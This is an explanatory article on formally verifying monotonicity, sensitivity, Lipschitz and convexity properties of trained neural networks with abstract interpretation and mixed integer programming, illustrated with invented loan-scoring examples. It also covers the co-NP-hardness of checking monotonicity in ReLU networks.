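# Verifying monotonicity and other derivative properties of trained neural networks with abstract interpretation

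## What does it mean to verify a trained network's derivatives?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove how a trained network behaves over a whole range of inputs. Part of the field deals with derivatives, which describe how the output responds when an input changes. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a network and requires that the score never fall when an applicant's years of education rise and the rest of the application stays the same. A score that meets this requirement is monotone in education. The bank may also want to cap the score's sensitivity, so that a small difference in education cannot change the score by a large amount. Both requirements concern the slope of the score and apply to every possible applicant, most of whom appear in no data set.

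A monotone score is appealing partly because it makes decisions easier to justify. If the loan never shrinks as income grows, the bank can tell an applicant that she got more because she earns more. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) makes this argument for software that accepts or rejects people. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a score that falls as credit history improves as neither intuitive nor plausible. Standard training does not rule out such a score. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that it optimises accuracy and takes no account of monotonicity.

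Adding a year of education to each applicant on file and comparing the two scores tests the network only on those applicants. If ten thousand comparisons show no drop, the bank can still only guess about the rest. Income and debt vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible applicants. A computer can represent only finitely many of them, but that is still far too many to check one by one, as Albarghouthi (2021) remarks about images in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Twenty features with ten values each already make 10²⁰ combinations, and the score could still dip between two neighbouring grid points.

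Showing that a network violates the requirement is much easier than proving that it never does. One applicant whose score drops is enough to refute the requirement, and *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* presents a method for steering test cases towards such violations. But tests that find no violation don't prove that none exists. A common remedy during training, penalising negative slopes at the training points, has a similar limitation because it gives no guarantee at other inputs. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) calls this remedy heuristic and sets out to verify the slopes over the whole input domain.

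### Layers, activations and slopes

A trained network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another, built from two kinds of layers. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them and adds a constant called the bias. Training has already set the weights and biases. An activation layer applies one simple nonlinear function to each number separately. Two common activations are ReLU, which is max(0, x), and tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In a toy network from Singh and colleagues, the first affine layer turns the input (0.2, 0.3) into (0.5, −0.1), ReLU replaces the −0.1 with 0, and a second affine layer turns (0.5, 0) into the output (1, 0).

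The partial derivative of an output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when only that input moves. The Jacobian matrix arranges these rates in a grid, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A loan network with a single score has a Jacobian with one row, and the bank cares about the entry for education. If that entry is zero or above everywhere in a box of inputs, the score cannot fall as education rises inside the box. This is convenient because a derivative involves one applicant at a time, while the bank's original statement of monotonicity compares two. ReLU has no derivative at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so verifiers use a generalised derivative, the Clarke Jacobian, to cover such points.

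Software computes these entries by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation of a program in turn. Another method is to change an input by a small step and divide the resulting change in output by that step. This leaves an error that depends on the step size, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains, and shrinking the step eventually makes rounding errors worse. To illustrate automatic differentiation, suppose a single neuron computes an invented score y = tanh(2e − d), where e is education and d is debt, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The program has two operations, u = 2e − d and then y = tanh(u). For an applicant with e = 0.5 and d = 0.5, u is 0.5 and y is about 0.46.

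Forward mode computes a slope along with every value. To differentiate with respect to education, we start with slope 1 for e and slope 0 for d. The first operation then has slope 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. The slope of tanh at u is 1 − tanh(u)², which is 0.79 here. By the chain rule, the derivative is the product of these two slopes, 1.57. A second run with the starting slopes swapped gives the derivative with respect to debt, −0.79.

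Reverse mode runs the whole program first, keeps the intermediate values, and then works back from the output. It starts with 1 at y, obtains 0.79 at u, and multiplies by the two weights to get 1.57 for education and −0.79 for debt in the same pass. In general, forward mode needs one pass per input to fill the Jacobian, while reverse mode needs one per output. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* reports that a pass typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the original function. Reverse mode is therefore more efficient for a score with dozens of inputs and one output, but it needs memory for the stored values.

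Either way, differentiating the network produces another program, made of additions, multiplications and the slopes of activation functions. A verifier can analyse this program much as it would the network.

### An input region and a set of allowed slopes

A verification problem has a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition defines the input region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and the postcondition defines the set of acceptable results. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calls these the input specification and the output specification. In robustness, the most-studied application, the postcondition constrains the network's outputs. For example, every slightly brightened copy of a photograph of a dog must still get the label "dog".

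Singh and colleagues use the same scheme for derivatives. Write φ for the input region, f′(φ) for the set of all derivatives that occur in it, and ψ for the allowed set. The verifier then has to show that

f′(φ) ⊆ ψ.

For the bank's monotonicity requirement, f′ is the partial derivative with respect to education and ψ contains all non-negative numbers. For a sensitivity cap of 2.5, ψ contains the numbers from −2.5 to 2.5.

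The value of a proof depends on the region of inputs it covers. A global property covers every input the network could receive, whereas a local one covers a neighbourhood around one example. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* treats global properties as markedly harder to verify. A local region can still be large. In a case study on the Adult data set, used to predict income level, Singh and colleagues hold most of a person's features fixed and let five vary together. One such region lets age run from 33.2 to 44.1, the education score from 9.05 to 11.1 and weekly hours from 35.5 to 45.4, with further ranges for capital gains and losses. It contains infinitely many possible people and some impossible ones, since its range for capital losses starts at −73.7. A proof over the whole region still covers the possible people, but a failed proof is harder to interpret because the failure may come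 from inputs that never occur.

### Running the derivative program on a box

Nobody can compute f′(φ) by evaluating infinitely many points. Abstract interpretation, a framework that Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs, replaces a set of values with a simpler shape that contains it. The abstract domain is the family of shapes that the analysis may use, and each shape in it is an abstract element. In the interval domain, an element consists of a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Every operation in the program then needs an abstract transformer, a rule that carries a shape through the operation. With numbers from Albarghouthi, the interval rules for addition and multiplication work like this:

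[1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205] and [−1, 1] × [−3, −2] = [−3, 3].

The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower limits to the sum of their upper limits. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their limits. All four are needed because a negative factor can turn a lower limit into an upper one.

An abstract transformer is sound if its output contains every value that the operation can produce from the input shape. The output may also contain values that the operation cannot produce. A chain of sound transformers is also sound, so designers can prove one transformer sound for each operation and reuse these transformers on any network built from those operations.

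Derivative verification puts the two techniques together. It takes the program that automatic differentiation produces, feeds in the whole input region in place of a single applicant, and inspects the range that comes out. Here is the education derivative of the invented score, first for one applicant and then for every applicant with e and d between 0 and 1:

| Step of the derivative program | One applicant (e = d = 0.5) | All applicants (e and d in [0, 1]) |
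|---|---|---|
| u = 2e − d | 0.5 | [−1, 2] |
| t = tanh(u) | 0.46 | [−0.76, 0.96] |
| q = t × t | 0.21 | [−0.73, 0.93] |
| s = 1 − q | 0.79 | [0.07, 1.73] |
| derivative = 2 × s | 1.57 | [0.14, 3.47] |

The final range lies entirely above 0, so a few operations on pairs of numbers have proved that this score rises with education for every applicant in the box. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) applies the same test to a network trained on the Adult data, but with tighter bounds than plain intervals. The predicted confidence in a high income counts as increasing in a feature when the lower bound on the relevant Jacobian entry is above 0.

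The upper limit of 3.47 is too high. The true derivative never exceeds 2, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. The error enters at the third step, where the multiplication rule treats the two factors of a square as unrelated. It multiplies −0.76 by 0.96 and gets a negative lower limit, although a square cannot be negative. Intervals record the range of each quantity but not how quantities are related. Albarghouthi gives a more extreme example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the interval rules return [−1, 1].

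Richer domains keep some of these connections. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which range between −1 and 1. Several quantities can share the same noise symbol, so if x = 0.5 + 0.5ε, then x + (−x) is exactly 0. Linear bounds enclose a quantity between two linear functions of earlier quantities. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to substitute these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain.

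### Proved, refuted or inconclusive

The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It can return any of the three for the invented score, depending on the bank's cap on sensitivity to education.

If the cap is 3.5, the computed range [0.14, 3.47] lies below it, which proves the property. If the cap is 1.5, the applicant in the middle column of the table refutes the property with a derivative of 1.57. This applicant is a concrete counterexample that anyone can rerun. If the cap is 2.5, the property is true because the derivative never exceeds 2, so no search will find a counterexample. But the computed range reaches 3.47, so the bounds do not prove the property either, and the verdict is inconclusive. An overlap between the computed range and the forbidden values is not evidence of a violation, because the transformers may have added every value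 in the overlap.

A sound method never returns "proved" for a false property. A complete method, given enough time, proves every true property and refutes every false one. One pass of interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the cap of 2.5 shows. Developers accept this incompleteness because complete methods can require too much computation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies exact monotonicity checking for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

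An analyst can often improve an inconclusive verdict by splitting the box into smaller boxes and bounding each one separately, or by using a more precise transformer. For the invented score, a dedicated rule for squaring is enough. It gives [0, 0.93] for q, so the derivative lies in [0.14, 2], which proves the cap of 2.5. On a larger network, the time budget may run out before either method succeeds, and the verdict stays "unknown".

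Derivative programs have more places where this kind of error can arise than the networks they come from. By the product rule, one multiplication in the original becomes two in the derivative, and a division leads to four nonlinear operations. Singh and colleagues put the overall increase in nonlinear operations at two to five times. They argue that analysing derivative code like any other code loses too much precision, so they build abstract transformers for whole patterns, such as an activation's slope multiplied by an incoming derivative. Li and colleagues instead add the derivative computation to the network's graph as extra nodes and bound those nodes with the same linear relaxation techniques they use for the network itself.

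## How are monotonicity and sensitivity stated as formal properties?

There are two ways to write down the bank's rule about education. The relational form compares two applicants who differ only in that feature. Wurm uses it to study how hard monotonicity is to decide. For a network N, an input region A and a feature i, the network is monotone in i if

N(x) ≤ N(x′) for all x and x′ in A with x′ − x = t·eᵢ and t ≥ 0.

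The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so x′ is the same applicant with t more units of feature i. A network with several outputs must satisfy the inequality for each output.

In the derivative form, Singh and colleagues call f monotonically increasing in feature i over a region φ if

∂f/∂xᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every x in φ,

and monotonically decreasing if this derivative is never above 0. A verifier for the relational form has to reason about two copies of the network with linked inputs, but the derivative form needs only one derivative program.

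### Why the region must contain the path between two applicants

Singh and colleagues describe the derivative form as equivalent to the relational one. On a box this is correct, and the proof is short. Take an applicant x and a second applicant x′ = x + t·eᵢ with t > 0. The mean value theorem states that a differentiable function has, at some point of a segment, a slope equal to its average slope over the whole segment. So there is a point z between x and x′ with

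f(x′) − f(x) = t · ∂f/∂xᵢ(z).

If the partial derivative at z is at least 0, the score has not fallen. For the converse, the partial derivative at x is the limit of (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x))/h as h shrinks to 0. If the relational form holds, none of these quotients is negative, so the limit isn't either. ReLU networks need a version of the argument that uses the Clarke Jacobian.

The theorem does not specify where z lies, so the derivative test must cover the whole segment, including applicants whom the bank never meant to compare. Otherwise it can miss a decrease. For example, the function f(x) = x(x − 3)² has slope 3(x − 1)(x − 3), which is at least 0 for x ≤ 1 and for x ≥ 3. On a region made of the two intervals [0, 1] and [3, 4], the derivative test succeeds at every point. But f(1) = 4 and f(3) = 0, so the score drops by 4 across the gap between two permitted inputs.

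A region in one piece can have the same defect. If the region is U-shaped, a horizontal line through both arms crosses the gap between them, and the score can fall across that gap. Boxes don't have this defect, and neither do the regions that Wurm allows, because linear inequalities always define a convex region. The defect can arise when an analyst removes impossible combinations of features from a box, or builds a region from separate clusters of real applicants.

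The derivative form can also be stricter than the bank needs. Suppose education is recorded in whole years, and the score dips slightly after 12 years but recovers before 13. The derivative is negative during the dip, even though no comparison between whole years violates the rule.

### Other properties written as bounds on derivatives

Singh and colleagues collect properties that restrict derivatives over a region of inputs. The table applies the main ones to a made-up score, y = tanh(2e − d), where education e and debt d each range from 0 to 1. If s is the slope of tanh at 2e − d, the partial derivatives are ∂y/∂e = 2s and ∂y/∂d = −s. Over this region, s lies between 0.07 and 1.

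| Property | Requirement throughout the region | Result for the invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing in education | ∂y/∂e ≥ 0 | Holds: the derivative is at least 0.14 |
| Sensitivity to debt at most K | −K ≤ ∂y/∂d ≤ K | Holds for K = 1 |
| Local Lipschitz constant at most L | Norm of the Jacobian ≤ L | Holds for L = 3 if distance means the largest change in any input |
| Education ranks above debt | ∂y/∂d < ∂y/∂e | Holds: one is always negative, the other positive |
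| Concave in education | ∂²y/∂e² ≤ 0 | Holds only where 2e ≥ d |
| No maximum or minimum inside the region | The two first derivatives are never both 0 | Holds |

**Sensitivity.** If the absolute value of the slope is at most K, moving the feature by t changes the score by at most K·t, again by the mean value theorem. For the invented score, moving debt by 0.1 changes the result by at most 0.1. Singh and colleagues only require ∂f/∂xᵢ ≤ K. A slope of −100 satisfies that inequality, so a bank that wants to rule out sudden drops needs a lower limit as well.

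K also depends on the units. The Adult network takes standardised inputs, so its slopes are changes per standard deviation. The ranges given for its input box imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 years for education and 13.6 years for age. A standardised slope of 1 is then about 0.39 per year of education but only 0.07 per year of age. Rescaling by a positive number never changes the sign of a slope, so monotonicity doesn't depend on the units.

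**Local Lipschitz bounds.** A sensitivity cap concerns one feature, whereas a Lipschitz bound allows all inputs to move at once. The local Lipschitz constant of f on a region is the supremum, over all pairs of different points in it, of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

For a smooth function on an open convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the norm of the Jacobian. This can fail if the region is not convex. For example, if a region consists of two disconnected pieces, a function that is 0 on one and 1 on the other has a zero Jacobian everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is not zero.

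*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* measures distance by the largest change in any single coordinate. The matching norm for the Jacobian J is its largest row sum of absolute values:

‖J‖∞ = maxₖ Σⱼ |Jₖⱼ|.

If every input changes by at most ε, output k changes by at most ε times the sum for row k. The invented score has one row, (2s, −s), whose absolute values sum to 3s, which reaches 3 wherever 2e = d. Near such a point, raising education by 0.01 and lowering debt by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03.

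The correct norm for the gradient depends on how distance between inputs is defined. For a function with one output, Singh and colleagues write the condition as ‖∇f‖ ≤ L, using the same symbol for the size of the gradient and the distance between inputs. This works if both are Euclidean, which gives √5, or about 2.24, for the invented score. If distance is the largest coordinate change, the size of the gradient must be the sum of its entries' absolute values. Using its largest entry would give 2, which is too small because the change of 0.03 already exceeds what that bound allows.

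Wurm points out that individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, is also a Lipschitz condition.

**Ranking two features.** Explanation methods often use the derivative with respect to a feature as a measure of its influence. To prove that feature 1 matters more than feature 2 across a region, Singh and colleagues require

∂f/∂x₂(x) < ∂f/∂x₁(x) for every x in φ.

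They prove it by showing that the largest value of the left side is below the smallest value of the right side. This condition is sufficient for the ranking but not necessary. If the two slopes are 1 + x and 2 + x for x between 0 and 2, the second is always larger by exactly 1, but their ranges [1, 3] and [2, 4] overlap. Bounding the difference between the slopes as a single quantity can avoid this problem if the abstract domain tracks the terms they share.

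The inequality compares signed slopes, but influence usually means the size of an effect, whatever its sign. For the score tanh(e − 3d), the inequality ranks education above debt, although debt has three times the effect. Comparing absolute values would rank debt first. The ranking also depends on the units. With the standard deviations above, a standardised slope of 0.5 for age is larger than 0.4 for education, but per year education has roughly four times the effect of age.

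**Convexity.** Second derivatives describe how a slope itself changes. A bank might want the benefit of education to taper off, so that each extra year adds no more than the year before. That is concavity in education. The general condition uses the Hessian H(x), the matrix of all second partial derivatives at x. A twice differentiable function is convex on a box if

vᵀH(x)v ≥ 0 for every x in the box and every direction v,

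and concave if the expression is never positive. Checking each feature's own second derivative is not enough for convexity in all features together. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has a positive diagonal, but v = (1, −1) gives −2.

For the invented score, the second derivative in education is −8·tanh(2e − d)·s. When education is restricted to [0.5, 1], the tanh factor lies between 0 and 0.96, so interval multiplication bounds the second derivative within [−7.7, 0]. This proves that the score is concave in education on that range. The method is of little use for ReLU networks because their second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist, whether or not the network is convex. For example, small ReLU networks can represent both |x|, which is convex, and −|x|, which is not.

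Mixed second derivatives measure interactions, such as how the effect of education changes with debt, and Singh and colleagues include bounds on these too. In optimisation, a program searching for the maximum of a smooth function can discard the interior of a box of inputs if the gradient is proved to be never zero there. Singh and colleagues also describe a compiler that uses the range of the gradients to choose a number format that won't overflow.

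### Choices that change what a proof covers

What a proof of monotonicity establishes depends partly on whether a slope of 0 counts. The definitions above allow it, and Wurm calls monotonicity inherently non-strict. The Adult experiment in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* uses a strict test, which requires a slope above 0. A score that ignores education is both increasing and decreasing in education under the non-strict definition, but it fails the strict test. ReLU networks often have flat areas, so the strict test can reject a network whose score never falls as education rises. The non-strict version fits a rule that the score must not fall, while the strict one suits a bank that promises some reward for every extra year of education.

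Whether a monotonicity proof succeeds can depend on the values of the other features as well as the one under test. For example, the score e(1 − 2d) has slope 1 − 2d in education. With debt fixed at 0.2, the slope is 0.6 and the proof succeeds, but at debt 0.8 the slope is −0.6 and it fails. The Adult experiment varies one feature at a time across its full range in the data and holds the rest at one test example's values. Singh and colleagues vary five features together, but over narrower ranges. Neither region contains the other, so success rates on the two kinds of region are not directly comparable.

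Separate monotonicity proofs for individual features can be combined on a box. Suppose the score is increasing in income and decreasing in debt throughout the same box. An applicant with more income and less debt than another cannot score lower, because we can change income first and debt second without leaving the box. Wurm also describes a more general rule, in which a matrix A defines the order and the output at y must be at least the output at x whenever Ax ≤ Ay. This covers pairs of applicants who differ in several features at once.

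"Monotone at a point" can describe how the point compares with other inputs or how the score changes near it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* uses the first meaning. It starts from a data point x and searches for a monotonicity adversarial example, an input that should score no higher than x but does. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 2 as education goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 as education reaches 2. The check succeeds at education 1 because no lower education level scores higher, even though the score starts falling immediately above 1. At education 2, the check finds a violation because education 1 scores higher.

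*A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* uses the sign of the partial derivative at the point instead. That sign alone guarantees nothing at any fixed distance, but a Lipschitz constant for the derivative gives a ball around the point in which the sign cannot change. For example, if the slope at x is 0.5 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays non-negative within a distance of 0.25. Enough of these balls can cover a whole domain. The argument works for smooth activations such as tanh, but not for ReLU, whose slope can jump.

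Whether a property should cover the whole domain depends on what the features mean. Singh and colleagues observe that global properties are difficult to formulate for images and text, where individual features have no clear meaning. Income and debt do have clear meanings, and Wurm notes that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. Such a requirement applies across the whole domain, so proofs around a hundred test examples do not establish it.

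### Categories have no slope

Many features in tabular data are categories, such as type of employment. A one-hot encoding gives each category its own input and sets one of these inputs to 1 and the others to 0. In the Adult network that Singh and colleagues study, 81 of the 87 inputs come from such encodings.

A partial derivative for the "self-employed" input describes a tiny increase in that input while the other employment inputs stay fixed, a change no applicant can make. A positive derivative therefore does not show that self-employed applicants score higher than employees. The useful property is relational. It requires the score with one category to be at least the score with the other for every allowed setting of the other features. Wurm formalises counterfactual fairness similarly, requiring the predicted class to stay the same when a map changes a protected feature, for instance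 by replacing t with 1 − t.

Derivatives can still give a sufficient condition. Moving from category a to category b lowers input a from 1 to 0 while raising input b from 0 to 1. If ∂f/∂x_b − ∂f/∂x_a is at least 0 along this path, the score does not fall. But the points in between are mixtures of categories that no real applicant has, and a negative slope there can make the proof fail even when the property holds for all real applicants.

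The encoding also affects proofs about continuous features. Singh and colleagues keep the one-hot inputs fixed, so each proof covers one combination of categories. Letting every one-hot input range over [0, 1] would cover all combinations in one run, but it would also include mixtures of categories.

### A rising class score can go with a falling probability

Classifiers usually compute a logit, or raw score, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities. Suppose the bank's network has the logits

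z₁ = 1 + e for "approve" and z₂ = 3e for "refuse".

The approval logit z₁ and the refusal logit both rise with education e. At e = 0 they are 1 and 0, so the probability of approval is 0.73. At e = 1 they are 2 and 3, and the probability drops to 0.27. A verifier that bounds only the slope of z₁ would correctly prove that the approval logit increases, even though more education turns an approval into a refusal.

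With two classes, the derivative of the first probability is

∂p₁/∂e = p₁·p₂·(∂z₁/∂e − ∂z₂/∂e).

The probabilities are positive, so the sign of the probability's derivative depends only on the difference between the logits' slopes, which here is 1 − 3 = −2. A verifier can handle this by adding an affine layer that computes z₁ − z₂ and verifying the derivative of that output. With more than two classes, it is enough to show that z₁ rises at least as fast as every other logit.

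*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* defines a classifier's outputs as the values of the last affine layer, before any softmax. The rising confidence it reports in the Adult experiment is therefore a rising logit for high income. If low income has its own logit, showing that confidence rises also requires a bound on the derivative of the difference between the two logits.

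A network with a single score z, like the one Singh and colleagues use, avoids the problem. The usual conversion to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), always rises with z, so the probability's slope with respect to an input has the same sign as the score's. The conversion does change the size of the slope. Its own slope is at most 1/4, so a sensitivity cap of K on the raw score becomes a cap of K/4 on the probability.

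### Lipschitz bounds on properties instead of values

Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, propose a definition without derivatives. They first replace each input and each output by a property of interest and then compare distances between the properties:

distance(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k · distance(η(x), η(y)) for all x and y.

Here η keeps only the chosen property of an input, and ρ does the same for an output. If both keep everything, the inequality is the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

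One example is a simple malware detector that counts how often the letter "a", standing for a malicious pattern, occurs in a file. An observer sees only the band that contains the count (0–9, 10–19 and so on). The input property is the number of times each byte occurs, and the input distance is the number of single-byte edits. One edit changes the count by at most 1, so it moves the result by at most one band, which counts as a distance of 10. The condition therefore holds with k = 10. No smaller k works, because adding an "a" to a file with nine of them moves the result to the next band. If the input property were file length, no finite k would work, because ten "a"s and ten "b"s have the same length but fall in different bands.

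A Jacobian bound could not express this requirement, because files are discrete. It would also be misleading if the bank rounds the network's score into grades. The grade's derivative is 0 wherever it exists, so a derivative check would miss every jump between grades. The abstract definition covers these jumps but can be too strict. If income can take any real value, two incomes on either side of a grade boundary can be arbitrarily close while their grades stay a fixed distance apart, so no finite k satisfies the definition. Restricting income to whole euros would solve this problem, because different incomes would then differ by at least 1.

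The same inequality can express relational monotonicity because the distances may be asymmetric and infinite. Let the distance from x to x′ be 0 if the two inputs are equal except that feature i may be larger in x′, and infinite otherwise. Let the distance from score a to score b be max(a − b, 0). If η and ρ discard no information, the inequality holds exactly when the score never falls as feature i alone increases.

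Campion and colleagues prove their abstract version of Lipschitz continuity by following a program's syntax, with rules for basic commands, sequences, choices and loops. Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another, but the abstract version does not compose in general, because the property observed at the end of one step may differ from the one the next step needs at its start. A layer-by-layer proof for a neural network would have to make these properties match from each layer to the next.

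## How hard is an exact answer, and what can exact solvers do?

An exact answer to the bank's monotonicity question is either a proof that the score never falls as education rises, or a pair of applicants for whom it falls. A finite search can always settle the question for a ReLU network. Each ReLU is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and returns 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is an affine function of its inputs, and linear programming can search all the inputs that produce this pattern. But the number of possible patterns doubles with each ReLU, so twenty ReLUs have about a million and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

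### Why monotonicity is hard to decide

Wurm proves that deciding monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. A problem belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the on/off pattern of the network's ReLUs for each of two applicants. With both patterns fixed, a linear program finds a pair whose score falls. "Complete" means that a fast algorithm for monotonicity would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in co-NP. That is possible only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

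The hardness proof starts from a logical formula, a list of m clauses such as "a or b or not c". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Wurm turns it into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Inputs can also take values in between, so the construction must keep an input of 0.6 from counting as both partly true and partly false. It does this by giving "a" the value 2z − 1 and "not a" the value 1 − 2z for an input z, each clipped to the range from 0 to 1. At 0.6 these values are 0.2 and 0. A clause's value is the sum of the values of its three parts, clipped in the same way, and M(z) is the sum over all clauses.

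When every input is 0 or 1, M counts the satisfied clauses. Any other input scores no higher than the one we get by rounding it to zeros and ones. So M reaches m if the formula is satisfiable and otherwise never exceeds m − 1. The function

g(z) = ReLU(M(z) − (m − 1))

is therefore zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and reaches 1 somewhere if it is satisfiable. The last step adds an input t between 0 and 1 and defines the output

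N(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is zero everywhere, N is 0 for every t, and a constant function counts as increasing. If g(z) = 1 for some z, the output at that z falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. So N is increasing in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, the formula with the two clauses "a" and "not a" has m = 2, but M never exceeds 1, so g is zero. Without the second clause, m is 1 and g equals 1 at z = 1, so the output there is 1 − t, which falls as t rises. For n variables, the network has only 4n + 2m + 3 nodes, so it is quick to build.

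Interval verification, which means checking whether a network's outputs stay within given limits over a region, is also co-NP-complete, so monotonicity is as hard to check as robustness in the worst case. Wurm does not claim the ReLU result as new. He credits his earlier paper on rules extracted from a network to summarise its behaviour, which had already shown that checking a monotonicity rule is co-NP-complete. The 2026 proof uses a network built only from ReLUs, without assuming a threshold activation, and it extends to other activations.

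For the usual sigmoidal activations, the extension gives a stronger lower bound, ∀ℝ-hardness, which means that deciding monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. Fixing an on/off pattern doesn't help, because a sigmoidal activation has no straight pieces that a linear program could handle. Wurm sees this as the reason monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or give up completeness.

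These results concern the worst case, and a network built from a logical formula looks nothing like a trained credit model. But Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian that, under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete ReLU verifier runs in expected polynomial time even after small random noise is added to every weight and bias. The noise is still added to a worst-case network, so the running times of actual solvers are better evidence for trained networks.

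### Finding the smallest slope with an integer program

The method in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* looks for the smallest slope anywhere in the region. If it is at least 0, the network is increasing. Consider an invented score with two ReLUs, where education e and debt d run from 0 to 1:

y = 2·ReLU(e − d) − ReLU(e − d − 0.5).

Its slope in education is 2z₁ − z₂, where each z is 1 if the corresponding ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Interval analysis treats z₁ and z₂ as unrelated and gives the range [−1, 2], which is inconclusive. But the second ReLU is on only when e − d exceeds 0.5, and then the first is on too, so the true minimum slope is 0.

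A mixed integer linear program can express this connection. It is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a ReLU's input p lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, two constraints tie z to p:

p ≤ u·z and p ≥ l·(1 − z).

The first constraint forces z to be 1 when p is positive, and the second forces it to be 0 when p is negative. The solver first lets z₁ and z₂ take fractional values, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. Its minimum is −0.67, which is too low for a proof. The solver then tries the two values of z₁ separately. With z₁ = 1, the slope is at least 1. With z₁ = 0, e − d is at most 0, so z₂ must be 0 and the slope is 0. The slope is therefore never negative, which completes the proof. On larger networks, the solver can stop as soon as its lower bound reaches 0, without finding the exact minimum.

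Suppose the second ReLU had weight −3 instead of −1. The slope would be −1 whenever both ReLUs are on, and the solver could return an applicant with e = 0.9 and d = 0.1. Her score would be 0.7, and raising e to 1 would lower it to 0.6.

A simpler test multiplies the weights along every path from the feature to the output and accepts the network if no product is negative. The original toy score is increasing but fails this test because of its second ReLU. Trained networks fail it too. In one network that passed the integer program, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had negative products.

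In 2020, the check took under 4 seconds on a 48-core machine for two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons. These networks predicted reoffending from COMPAS, a data set of criminal records. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* describes exact solutions as impractical with around 1,000 integer variables.

Most networks do not pass the check after ordinary training, so the method alternates between training and checking. During training, a penalty on negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs pushes the network towards monotonicity. If the solver then finds a negative slope, the penalty's weight goes up tenfold and training starts again. The first version of the penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below 0, and adding a small constant fixed this.

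The table compares the resulting networks with deep lattice networks, which are monotone by construction. RMSE is root mean square error, so lower is better.

| Data set | Features (monotone ones) | Parameters | Certified network | Deep lattice network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 13 (4) | 23,112 | 68.8% accuracy | 67.9% |
| Blog Feedback | 276 (8) | 8,492 | 0.158 RMSE | 0.161 |
| Loan Defaulter | 28 (5) | 8,502 | 65.2% accuracy | 65.1% |
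| Chest X-Ray | 4 and an image (2) | 12,792 | 66.3% accuracy | 65.4% |

The certified networks are smaller than the competing models and at least as accurate, but most of the differences are small and each figure averages only three runs. Every method in the comparison produces a monotone model, so the results don't show how much the monotonicity requirement itself reduces accuracy.

### Deeper networks and exact Lipschitz constants

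In a network with several hidden layers, the slope along a path contains a product of on/off variables, one per layer, and a linear program cannot contain products. Giving each product its own binary variable would take 8,000 binary variables for three hidden layers of 20 neurons. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* instead cuts a deep network into blocks of two layers and checks each block separately. If every block is increasing, so is the whole network, but an increasing network can contain blocks that are not. For example, one block might compute a risk that falls with education, and the next a score that falls with risk. The score then rises with education, although neither block is increasing. Training with a penalty on each block avoids this problem, but the check may well fail on a network trained without the penalty.

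Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, handle the products differently. Their method, LipMIP, encodes both the network and the reverse pass of automatic differentiation in one mixed integer program. The forward part sets the on/off variable a of each ReLU. The backward part starts with the output weights and works back through the layers. At each ReLU it multiplies the incoming derivative v by a. If v lies between l and u, four linear inequalities define the product y = a·v:

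l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and v − u·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ v − l·(1 − a).

The constraints force y = v when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. Because y is continuous, the gradient needs at most one binary variable per ReLU, or 60 instead of 8,000 in the example above. The limits l and u come from interval analysis of the forward and backward passes, so the exact method starts with abstract interpretation. If the intervals show that a ReLU is always on or always off, it needs no binary variable.

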